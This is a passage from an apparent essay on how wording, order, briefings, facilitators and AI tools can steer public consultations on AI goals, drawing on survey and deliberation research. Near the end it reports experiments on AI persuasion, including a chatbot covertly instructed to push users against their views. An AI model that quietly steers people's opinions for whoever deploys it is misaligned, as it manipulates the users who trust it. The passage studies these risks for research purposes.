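The standard example of equivalence framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One group could either save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group was offered the same programmes described in terms of deaths. They could either accept 400 deaths for certain or take a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would, and only 22% chose the certain option.

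If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently after reading the other version. Their choices may still have been reasonable, even though the disease and the programmes were the same in both versions. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, David Mandel (2014) found that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain option sound better than it does in the version about deaths. When Mandel made it explicit that the numbers were exact, the effect disappeared.

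Being swayed by emphasis framing is much harder to call an error. Suppose someone supports a rule on medical AI after hearing that it will protect patients, but opposes it after hearing that it will delay new treatments. Both claims may be true, and a person who had not thought of one of them has learned something relevant. The political scientist James Druckman (2001) reviewed claims that framing shows citizens to be incompetent. He found some isolated cases, but concluded that people mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way. But the process can still be unfair. If the organiser mentions only the protection of patients, people can reason well from what they have heard and still give the answer the organiser wanted.

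### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment in which half of a sample of Americans said whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half said whether it should forbid them. The pollster Kathy Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, gives the result: 75% would "not allow" the speeches, but only 54% would "forbid" them. The same asymmetry appeared in 36 later replications in ten countries and seven languages, according to Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*

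On other topics the gap varies a lot. In New Zealand in 1989, 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that it should forbid them. But in an American survey that year about a speech by an "admitted communist", 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) covers all the research since 1940, finds a large average effect with a huge variance, and stresses the strength of people's attitudes as an explanation. This fits Frankovic's suggestion that people without strong opinions won't endorse either option, so they say no to both "forbid" and "allow". If that is right, questions about AI should be unusually sensitive to the choice of verb, because few people have firm views on how a chatbot ought to behave.

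Forbidding something and not allowing it are logically the same, but *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'. An explanation for the forbid/allow asymmetry* attributes the different results to how people interpret the answer options, rather than to an error like the one in the disease problem. "Forbid" is a strong word, and people with the same attitude translate it into yes or no differently depending on the verb. On this account, both questions measure the attitude equally well, and neither percentage is the true one. This is awkward for an organiser who has to publish a single number, because both of Rugg's versions give a majority for restricting the speeches, but only one would pass a two-thirds threshold.

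Adding a word that appeals to something people value can also change their answers. In a 1974 American survey, 65.8% of respondents thought that a person who opposes all religion should be "allowed to speak", while 71.7% of another group thought such a person should be "allowed the freedom to speak". The Snohomish proposal, which failed with 79%, needed less than that six-point difference to pass. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. They found the effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries, and only where freedom is an especially prominent value. An organiser of a global consultation could therefore translate a question faithfully into every language and still influence the answers in some countries but not in others.

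### Order, agreement and answer scales

Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones. In a 1948 American survey, 37% of one group said the United States should let in communist reporters to send news home. In another group, 73% agreed after first being asked whether a communist country like Russia should let in American reporters. Most people apparently want to be even-handed once reminded that the other side has the same claim. A consultation on AI could similarly raise support for letting foreign inspectors into American laboratories by first asking whether Chinese laboratories should admit American inspectors.

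People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are offered. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) reports that about 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57% of a comparable group agreed with the reverse. An organiser could have published either as the majority view. The usual remedy is to ask people to choose between the two sides. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, did this in 1974 with an item on women in politics, and that the change affected the answers both then and in a repeat eight years later.

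People's tendency to agree with statements matters for platforms such as Polis, where every item is a statement. The tendency is probably stronger for vague and pleasant statements, which would push specific ones down the ranking. If it were equally strong for all statements, it would raise every score without changing the ranking. A platform could check by showing a random half of voters the opposite of each statement.

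The answer scale matters too, because people treat it as information about what is normal. In *Response Scales*, Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) asked Germans how much television they watched a day. When the top answer was "more than 2½ hours", about 16% chose it. When the scale started at "up to 2½ hours" and offered several longer times, about 38% reported watching more than that. Even the numbers printed next to the labels can matter. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knäuper and colleagues (1991) asked people to rate their success in life on an 11-point scale. About 34% put themselves in the lower half, including the midpoint, when the scale ran from 0 to 10, but only 13% did when it ran from −5 to 5. People seem to read a negative number as failure rather than as a lack of success. OpenAI's participants rated criteria from −10 to 10, so they may have been reluctant to go below zero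 for criteria they simply thought unimportant.

Most of these effects are old, but they have held up better than most old findings in psychology. *Investigating variation in replicability* (2014) retested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and ten replicated consistently. Those ten included the disease problem, the forbid/allow asymmetry, the even-handedness effect and the effect of high and low answer scales (BITSS's *A replication example* lists all 13). Two of the failures were "priming" effects, in which a glimpse of a flag or of money is supposed to change people's opinions, so an organiser probably gains nothing by printing a flag on the questionnaire.

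The even-handedness effect is the weakest of the four. Silber and colleagues report that it was statistically significant in only 36% of the samples, though very clear when the samples were combined. The samples averaged 176 people, so a modest effect would often be missed. Likewise, an organiser of a small consultation who tests two question orders on 100 people and finds no difference has little evidence that order doesn't matter.

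### One objective in three wordings

An organiser might revive an idea that Anthropic's moderators deleted and ask whether an AI agent should report a user to the police after finding evidence of a serious crime. The wording of the question could push people's answers for or against reporting.

| Wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Should AI companies forbid their agents to report users to the police? | People hesitate to say yes to "forbid", so more of them seem to accept reporting than if the question used "allow" |
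| Do you agree that an AI agent should report a user who commits a serious crime? | The tendency to agree raises support for reporting |
| Should people have the freedom to use an AI agent that will never report them to the police? | "Freedom" lowers support for reporting, at least in countries such as the United States |

The organiser could raise support further by first asking whether an accountant who discovers a fraud should report it. As a follow-up, the organiser might ask how sure the agent should be before it calls the police. Someone with no firm opinion may settle on 70% if the choices run from 50% to 90%, but that figure would look reckless if they ran from 90% to 99.9%.

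An honest organiser could write any of these questions, so wording is hard to police just by reading it. Giving two versions to random halves of the sample and publishing both results is much easier.

### Experiments on AI

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 change only the wording of a question about AI, and the cleanest comparison on slowing development dates from April 2023. The polling company YouGov asked one group of Americans whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It gave a second group an argument for the pause before asking, and a third group arguments for and against. Support was 58%, 61% and 60% respectively. These differences are small enough that they hardly matter, though the arguments were short and the proposal was mild.

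The closest recent test, of the language used to describe AI, also found very little effect. Many critics worry that words such as "think" and "decide" mislead the public about what AI systems are. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half read a version with human-like language, and the other half read the same content in plainer terms. For instance, readers of the human-like version read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to the mechanisms behind them.

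Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics such as who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, and whether AI will replace doctors and teachers. Hou and colleagues compared the changes on 13 measures. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. There could still be a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading about what AI "wants". But an organiser who removes such words from a briefing shouldn't expect the panel's conclusions to change.

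A further 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards they rated AI's effect on society as more negative. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if their ratings had changed than if they had not, which is overwhelming evidence of a change but doesn't measure its size. They also reported less confidence in safety testing, but that finding is less certain because the questions on testing were different before and after, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. The second set may have drawn more negative answers whatever people had read. Still, Hou and colleagues seem right that the substance of a text matters more than its style.

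Experiments that change the substance of a message do find effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans messages presenting AI's environmental impact as either good or bad. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and keener on subsidies for adopting AI. This is ordinary emphasis framing, since AI can both save energy and consume a great deal of it.

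Leaving out a detail can matter even more than choosing a favourable one. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes an experiment in which AI researchers imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. When the description didn't mention safeguards, 54% of 178 researchers supported the project and 20% opposed it. When it specified that there were none, 22% of 179 supported it and 56% opposed it. Many of these experts had presumably assumed that there would be some safeguards. An organiser who describes a product without mentioning its weak points benefits from the same assumption.

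In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants compare two proposals for regulating AI. The proposals can differ in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, whether the rules would be national or international, and whether their purpose would be to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Varying these features separately lets researchers work out how much the stated purpose alone affects participants' preferences. An organiser could copy this method, and the result would be useful in a case like Snohomish County's, where only one version of the question stated a purpose.

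The word "AI" can itself make poll results hard to interpret. In 2025 polls of Americans, Ipsos found respondents almost evenly split on whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found far more people concerned than excited. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reran one of the polls with 500 adults, interviewed them about their answers, and concluded that they had different things in mind when asked about "AI". Two people may answer differently because one is picturing a translation app and the other a robot army, even if they agree about both.

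*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) draws on a survey that used varied terms, including "robots/AIs", "LLMs" and "chatbots", and defends the variety as making the findings more robust. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn about attitudes across many technologies. Varied wording is less suitable for setting the objectives of one particular chatbot, for which the organiser should name the product and show people what it does.

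Pollsters can also put a counterargument into the question. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a survey of 1,741 registered voters in February 2026, in which people preferred rules on AI even at the risk of losing America's lead. Support is more impressive when people have heard an opposing argument. But to measure how much the argument reduced support, a pollster needs a second random group that doesn't hear it.

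### Whether discussion removes the effect

Participants in most of these experiments answered alone. Members of an assembly have days to talk, and one of them might point out that saving 200 people out of 600 means letting 400 die.

Experiments suggest that discussion can counteract framing if the group includes people who have seen different framings. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, had people read an article on campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. The article affected the opinions of people who didn't discuss it and of those who talked only with people who had read the same version. In groups that contained readers of both versions, discussion eliminated the effect. Where the article did affect opinions, the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again about ten days later.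 But an assembly usually votes at the end of the weekend, so framing could still influence its decision.

In *Political Preference Formation*, Druckman (2004) found much the same for equivalence framing, using problems like the one about the disease. Hearing the opposite wording, or talking to people who had seen it, largely removed the framing effect. Talking to people who had seen the same wording reduced it less, although expertise helped.

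In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and Druckman gave people different combinations of strong and weak arguments about managing urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people met it, and competition between frames changed their influence without eliminating it. Two equally strong frames tend to cancel out, but a strong one usually beats a weak one. A strong frame is one that people find persuasive, whether or not it is true. An organiser can therefore present both sides and still steer the panel by pairing the best argument for one side with a weak argument for the other.

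A lottery doesn't create the kind of mixed group that protected people from framing effects in these experiments. It mixes backgrounds and perhaps opinions, but everyone gets the same question from the same organiser, like the group in the Druckman and Nelson experiment in which everyone had read the same article. Participants do bring arguments from outside, and on a familiar issue such as abortion they would quickly supply the missing frame. But on when an AI agent should call the police, the organiser's description may be the only one most of them have heard. A panel whose members already think alike would be even more vulnerable, since nobody would have a reason to look for the other frame.

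Organisers could easily reproduce the protective condition by giving half of the tables one wording and half the other, letting them talk, and then reshuffling the tables so that each mixes people from the two halves. If the two halves still disagree when they vote, organisers should report both results. Surveys with no discussion, such as OpenAI's, can't do this, but they can at least show each participant both wordings and ask anyone whose answers conflict to choose between those answers.

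### Letting people write their own values

Another response is to drop set questions and let participants state their values in their own words. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that this opens the process to a different kind of steering. They call the approach "values-as-text", and use the term both for consultations that collect free statements on Polis and for companies' practice of writing an AI's principles as ordinary prose.

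Edelman and colleagues note that a text box accepts anything, and that people asked for their values often write slogans such as "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values". A slogan may express loyalty to a political side, or it may be shorthand for a considered view about community safety or the welfare of children. Whoever interprets it has to guess which. Because any phrase can go into a list of principles, political groups also have a reason to lobby for theirs. Edelman and colleagues conclude that AI systems may end up following the prevailing rhetoric, or the values of whoever has the most cultural power, instead of what the people affected would consider wise.

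They propose "thick models of value", which set rules for what counts as a value without deciding which values are right. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can build a sentence but not what they can say. Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, developed by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews each participant about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. A participant who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might, on reflection, mention opportunities for the girl to consult trusted mentors with more life experience.

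Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. An algorithm uses a graph of these judgements to find the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is high for a topic like abortion, but it measures satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a process that is easy to manipulate. A campaign group that learned the format could coach its members to describe their position as a form of attention.

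The more basic objection is that a structured interview is itself a frame. The person who cited the Bible may have meant that abortion is wrong and that the chatbot should say so. An interview about what to pay attention to turns this into a concern for mentors and conscience, which almost anyone can accept, so it may remove the disagreement along with the slogan. On one view of value that Edelman and colleagues describe, an interviewer should also exclude merely instrumental aims such as "acquiring wealth". A participant who is behind on the rent might reasonably want an AI that helps people make money, and might object to being told that this isn't a value. The question about becoming "wiser" also uses a loaded word, much like "freedom" in the American survey.

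Edelman and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many comparisons one could ask a person to make, so anyone who picks a few must already have a theory of what values are. They use this argument against surveys of preferences, but it applies equally to their own interviews. They would presumably reply that they admit to having a theory, whereas a text box only looks neutral. This reply has some merit, since outsiders can criticise an assumption more easily when it is written down.

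The script of an AI interviewer can at least be published. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes one for gathering opinions on AI policy. The interviewer must ask one question in each of its second and third messages and end the conversation in its fourth. It must not combine questions or request percentages. The ban on combined questions avoids the kind of confusion that arose over the Snohomish proposal on replacing staff. But a participant who reveals their real concern only in the last reply gets no follow-up, and one who thinks in trade-offs is never asked for percentages.

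An organiser could test whether such choices matter. Two teams with different theories of value could each write an interview, and participants could be randomly assigned to one or the other, half to each. If both interviews led to roughly the same objectives for the AI, the objection would be much weaker. If they didn't, the organiser would have to explain why one team's theory should decide what the public is taken to want.

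## Briefing materials, experts and facilitators

Few people have thought about when an AI agent should call the police, and fewer still know how such an agent works. An organiser who wants a considered answer therefore has to inform participants first, usually by commissioning a briefing, inviting experts to answer questions and hiring facilitators to run small groups. Software now does some of this work. Any of these steps can push a panel towards a particular answer, even when the question is fair.

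### Who writes the briefing

In a Deliberative Poll, participants receive a briefing before the weekend event with arguments for and against each proposal. The organiser's staff usually draft it, and a balance board, often called an advisory committee, reviews it. The board's members, who disagree about the issue, correct errors, ask for missing arguments and object to slanted wording. The organiser revises the text until every member finds it acceptable. Some boards also approve the speakers.

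Having opposing sides brief the participants works best where those sides already exist. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in Oregon in 2010, a panel studies a measure before it goes to a public vote. Panellists receive the text and an estimate of its cost, hear from campaigners on both sides, and question independent experts. Each campaign has a strong reason to point out the other's mistakes. But there are no such campaigns over what an AI model should aim at, so the organiser has to decide what the sides are before recruiting people to represent them.

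A board can also leave out a view that none of its members holds. Suppose it consists of an AI company's policy director and a campaigner who fears that advanced AI will kill everyone. They disagree about almost everything, but both expect AI to become extremely powerful, so neither has much reason to insist on a page for people who think the whole subject is overblown. If the organiser publishes the briefing and the board's objections a month before the panel meets, outsiders can spot such a gap in time for it to be filled.

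Balance boards and published briefings are sensible precautions, but nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether either makes a panel's conclusions less slanted. An organiser could easily run such an experiment by having two boards with different members each approve a briefing, then giving each version to a random half of the panel.

### What balance would mean

Suppose 90 out of 100 specialists think an AI safety test is unreliable, 10 trust it, and the organiser has an hour for the subject. Equal time gives each view 30 minutes and makes the experts look evenly divided. Proportional time gives the minority six minutes, which may not be enough to explain an unfamiliar argument. An organiser could defend either choice, and could pick whichever favoured the answer they wanted. Giving both views equal time and telling the panel how many specialists hold each one seems fairer than either.

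But someone has to decide who counts as a specialist. If most of the people who understand the test work for companies that sell AI, the split may reflect who hires whom more than it reflects the test. Many questions about AI also mix facts with values. Psychologists know more than most people about whether a frank conversation with a chatbot could harm a suicidal teenager, but they have no special authority on how to weigh that teenager's privacy against a parent's wish to know. An expert who answers both questions together gives the second answer the authority of the first. Oregon's separation of experts from campaigners helps with this.

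A harder problem is that AI companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. A company knows how it trained its model, what its internal tests found and what a change would cost, while outsiders mostly know what it has published. If the organiser keeps the company's staff away, as Snohomish County did with its own staff, the panel may have to guess. Inviting them makes the panel rely on witnesses who have a stake in the answer and whom nobody else in the room can contradict. For instance, OpenAI's worry that tailored political content would allow large-scale manipulation may well be right, but a panel that heard it only from the company could not judge how big the risk was.

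Advisers with opposing views are the usual safeguard, but they help little if only one of them has the facts. The organiser could let the company's critics send it written questions, then include its answers and any refusals to answer in the briefing. This is also untested, though courts have long used a similar procedure.

### Whether information or talk changes minds

If participants change their minds mainly while reading and listening, the people who write the briefing have more power than the facilitators. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that members of an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue changed their attitudes more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. They attribute this to "deliberation within", the private thinking people do as they take in evidence.

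This evidence comes from one jury, which received the information before the discussion. Jurors whose minds were easy to change may have changed them by then, which would make discussion appear to have little effect even if it can change minds. Jurors who expect to defend their views in front of others may also think harder while they listen.

In *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, Landemore and Mercier defend discussion with the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge what others tell them. Someone thinking alone tends to collect reasons for what they already believe, while other people are much quicker to notice the flaws in those reasons. If so, private reflection may have worked well in the Australian jury because the jurors had just heard witnesses who disagreed, and it would protect people poorly against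 a one-sided briefing.

A randomised experiment can separate the stages better, and the New Haven poll was partly designed to do this. It varied the order of its two topics. According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, everyone received a balanced briefing on both issues before the weekend, so researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had only had the chance to read about it so far. The formal sessions had a large effect on opinions about sharing tax revenue but only a slight effect on opinions about the better-known airport issue.

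So the weekend changed minds beyond what the reading had done, at least on the less familiar topic. But the formal sessions of a Deliberative Poll include experts as well as small groups, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people were responding to one another or to the panel of experts the organiser had picked.

Another experiment isolated the effect of discussion more directly. With the help of two sitting US senators, researchers recruited several hundred of their constituents to consider immigration reform. They randomly assigned people to discuss it online with others, to deliberate on their own, or only to receive information. Discussion with others was more beneficial than solitary deliberation on several measures. These benefits weren't necessarily changes of opinion, so the result doesn't refute Goodin and Niemeyer.

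Participants also learn from sources other than the organiser. In the summer of 2006, Esterling, Neblo and Lazer arranged for 12 members of Congress to discuss immigration policy with small groups of randomly drawn constituents. The constituents learned a good deal, mostly because they started paying attention to the subject outside the sessions. Such outside learning limits the effect of a biased briefing, but it also allows a company or campaign that knows who the panel members are to reach them through advertising between sessions.

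Even when researchers can show that a deliberation changed opinions, they may not know why. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) compared participants in a three-day poll with a control group. The participants became more liberal on immigration and greener on climate change. Sanders tested five explanations, including gains in knowledge, the quality of discussion and pressure to conform within small groups, and found none of them satisfactory. This would have made it hard to prove or disprove a claim that the organisers had steered people towards those views.

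Preparing participants to deliberate together, which is mostly the facilitators' job, may matter more than the briefing or the debate. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 forums and measured how consistently participants' preferences fitted their reasons. This consistency usually improved, and it improved most where organisers had first spent time building the group and helping participants agree on how to talk to one another.

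### Facilitators who take sides

In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) report a 2007 experiment in which the 107 students in a Yale University politics course voted on their own coursework. The vote was binding, and the students did not know they were in an experiment. In 24 groups of four to six, they spent 15 minutes discussing whether to write three short papers, or one short paper and one long one, and then voted by secret ballot. A graduate student moderated each group, and the researchers randomly assigned moderators either to stay neutral or to favour one of the options.

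Moderators who favoured an option read out three prepared statements for it, at the beginning, middle and end. Otherwise, they could only nod at remarks they were supposed to like and shake their heads at the others. They complained afterwards that the script had paralysed them and kept them from having any influence.

Moderators had a large influence on how students voted. With neutral moderators, 17% of students voted for the long paper. When the moderator favoured it, support was about 20 percentage points higher. Moderators who favoured the short papers raised support for those by about 14 points, though that estimate is less reliable because most students already wanted them. In a second discussion, about exams, moderators who backed the unpopular option cut support for the popular one by about 20 points.

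Students may defer to a graduate student more than a retired engineer on a citizens' panel would. The moderators also gave arguments for the view they endorsed, and the arguments themselves may have persuaded some students. An assembly that meets for several days gives other people more time to reply to a facilitator. But these moderators had only a few sentences, and a facilitator who can speak freely all weekend has many more chances to influence participants.

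Some real facilitators are much less restrained. One of the two researchers attended budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and watched moderators interrupt, shout at and threaten participants. Spada and Vreeland also describe a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. Differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes, and groups moved towards their moderator's preferences. The researchers there recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, so the groups may have had some influence on the moderators, though the moderators would have had to be both highly persuasive and easily persuaded.

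Facilitators can be trained to keep their opinions to themselves, and some evidence suggests that this helps. In another experiment that Spada and Vreeland cite, groups with active and passive moderators ended up with similar views when none of the moderators expressed an opinion. But facilitators can also steer a discussion without stating a view, for example by deciding what is on topic. The complaint in Snohomish was that facilitators kept ruling data centres off topic, and neither experiment tested the effect of such rulings.

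Rules of discussion can also change a result. In some of the Yale groups, no one could speak twice until everyone had been offered a turn. This rule raised support for the less popular option by 17 points in the first discussion but had no clear effect in the second. The rule is probably fair, but an organiser who expects to be in the minority has a selfish reason to adopt it.

Organisers can also rotate facilitators between tables, so that no table hears only one of them. The Yale experiment suggests why this might help, although nobody rotated moderators there. The researchers had moderators push in opposite directions in different groups, and the course requirements came out as they would have done anyway. However, rotation protects a panel only if its facilitators lean in different directions. If they all work for the same organisation and share its outlook, they will bring the same bias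 to every table.

Recording the sessions deals with that problem better, because an outsider can listen for interruptions, loaded summaries and topics that the facilitator cut short. The experiments described here don't test whether recording also makes facilitators behave better or makes participants more guarded.

### Whether the advantaged get their way

Even with a scrupulous facilitator, small groups might give too much weight to members who are used to being listened to. Research cited by Spada and Vreeland found that women had much less of a voice in group discussions than men, except in groups with many women or groups with few women that had to decide unanimously. Those who talk most do not necessarily get the result they want.

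Researchers who run Deliberative Polls tested for three distortions in 21 of them, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of group and issue. The researchers scored participants' attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1 before and after deliberation. Homogenisation means the spread of opinion within a group, measured by its standard deviation, shrinks. Polarisation means a group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale. Domination means it moves towards the initial average of the group's advantaged members, where "advantaged" means male, better educated, richer, or all three.

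| Distortion | How often it occurred | Average size on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the kind of advantage | −0.015 to 0.008 |

If groups moved at random, each distortion would occur about half the time. A negative size means that groups on average did the opposite, in this case becoming slightly more moderate. The averages are tiny even though people did change their views, with the average opinion on an issue shifting by about 0.09. For each kind of advantage taken separately, the advantaged and the disadvantaged moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further.

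This is strong evidence that well-run small groups do not routinely end up with the opinions of educated, wealthy men. The study measured attitudes, not speaking time, so it does not show that everyone got an equal hearing. It also covers only a format in which trained moderators keep order, nobody has to agree, and people answer a confidential questionnaire at the end. The Snohomish panel, by contrast, had to write recommendations, which gives an advantage to people who are comfortable drafting documents.

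Averages can also hide changes in individual opinions. If five members of a group become more supportive of a rule and five become less supportive by the same amount, the average stays the same. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) finds that opinions can reorganise after deliberation in complex ways that the standard measures of polarisation may miss.

The bigger limitation for detecting capture is that these measures compare members of a group with one another. If a slanted briefing moves everyone 0.1 towards the organiser's view, the spread within each group stays the same, and there is no reason to expect the movement to match what the advantaged members wanted. All three measures could therefore indicate no problem even though the organiser got the intended result.

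### Software that runs the discussion

More than 30,000 people have deliberated on Stanford University's Online Deliberation Platform, which replaces the human moderator with software. In October 2023, about 1,600 people in four countries used it to discuss generative AI. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) explains how it works. Between 8 and 15 people join a video call. Anyone who wants to speak presses a button, joins a queue that everyone can see, and gets 45 seconds. Someone who has been silent for about three minutes receives a private prompt to contribute. The group can vote to move on to the next item, and the software moves it on anyway if it runs well over time.

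The screen also shows arguments for and against each proposal. The organiser vets these arguments in advance, and the software tracks which ones the group has discussed least and includes some of those in its prompts. It never gives an opinion, summarises the discussion or corrects a false statement, so it can't do what the moderators at Yale did.

But the software does draw its prompts from the briefing's list of arguments. If the list leaves out an argument, the software won't raise it. If the list includes a bad argument that participants have sensibly ignored, the software may keep suggesting it. Someone who wanted to influence the discussion would therefore do better to edit the list than to tamper with the software. Gelauff and colleagues see a role for generative AI in drafting these lists for human experts to check, but a busy expert may be better at noticing mistakes than omissions.

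The organiser's staff can also watch a room without being seen, prompt a particular person to speak, and override a group's vote on whether to move on. They choose which arguments appear by default and usually set their order, although the software can randomise it. These powers have ordinary uses, such as helping a group that is stuck, but a dishonest organiser could use them to encourage allies and cut short an awkward discussion. The platform keeps recordings, transcripts and a log of relevant interventions, so an auditor could detect such abuse if the organiser hands over the log.

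Researchers in Finland compared the automated moderator with human ones by randomly assigning people to meet in person with a human moderator, on an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on Stanford's platform without one. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues report 671 participants in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings, according to Gelauff and colleagues, and a later trial in Nepal had mostly similar results. This is good evidence that removing the human moderator does little harm. It doesn't show whether the arguments on the screen are balanced, because a slanted list of arguments could move people equally in all three settings.

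### Software that writes the summary

A summary can change a result more easily than a speaking queue can, because it states people's views in words they didn't choose. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of a system called the "Habermas machine". Participants wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model then drafted several statements that the group might share, and the system predicted how each person would rank them and selected the likely favourite. Participants criticised this statement, and the model revised it. Across tests with 5,734 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the views of group members often moved closer together.

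The system was built to produce statements that people would endorse, and these may not fully report what people think. A vague sentence about respecting users may win more support than a precise one about when to overrule them. The round of criticism was a safeguard because people could object to a summary before it became final. Neither Anthropic's participants in 2023 nor OpenAI's in 2025 had that opportunity.

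Since then, researchers have proposed giving models a larger role in deliberation. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI can summarise thousands of contributions at little extra cost per person, which would let far more people deliberate. They think AI should be kept separate from formal decisions. They also warn that minority views are often underrepresented, both in models' training text and in the summaries they write. Stanford's platform now has a tool that condenses the questions from all its groups into a short list for the expert panel. The tool can also write new questions to represent clusters of similar ones.

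Summaries can leave out a minority's views without anyone intending it. Suppose 80 of 1,000 comments on a chatbot come from blind users who want it to describe images more fully. A summary of the five most common themes may omit their request. If it does, further summaries would too, because the same comments are always the least common. The request conflicts with nobody else's, so omitting it resolves no disagreement.

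The order of the comments can matter too. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), cited by Enríquez and colleagues, had models summarise tweets from three groups of people who write in different dialects. Changing the order of the tweets didn't affect how well the summaries read, but it significantly changed how fairly they represented each group, so an organiser can't detect the problem by reading a summary. Feeding in comments as they arrive may favour or disadvantage whoever answered first. It would be better to summarise the comments 20 times, shuffling them each time, and check how often each group's concerns appear. This would reveal the effect of order, but not a bias that appears in every run.

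### One model in every room

Human facilitators have biases, but they don't all have the same one. Suppose that 20 facilitators each run one table, and each shifts support for a proposal by 20 points in a random direction. Most of these errors cancel out, and the panel's overall result will typically be wrong by about 20/√20, or 4.5 points. If one AI model instead runs all 20 tables and pushes support up by 20 points at each, the overall result is wrong by 20 points. With 100 tables, the typical error from human facilitators falls to 2 points, while the error from the model is still 20.

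A shared bias is also harder to detect. If one human facilitator steers a table, its results may stand out from the rest, but when the same model steers every table in the same way, none of them stands out. The organiser may even cite the agreement between tables as evidence that the conclusions are sound.

Using several models would help, as would having human facilitators run some tables for comparison. But models from different companies can share a bias because they learn from much of the same text. For example, Enríquez and colleagues note that language models tend towards Western cultural values, and a global panel would not avoid this by using three American models. Human facilitators who have all had the same training are not fully independent either, so the figure of 4.5 points in the example is optimistic.

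### How far an AI could persuade a panel

A panel might also use an AI model as an expert to answer questions about the briefing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much influence that could have. The researchers had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chat by text with a persuader, and rate it again. The AI moved people about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed about 8 points, although they had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and stood to win cash prizes.

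The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words a reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. An organiser can copy this safeguard, one of the few that anyone has tested, by capping the length of an AI's answers. But the capped AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, about as much as a very good human advocate, which is too much for a source that is supposed to be neutral.

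In a target-setting process, a more likely worry than open persuasion is that a company supplying the AI quietly instructs it to favour one answer. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to this on 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

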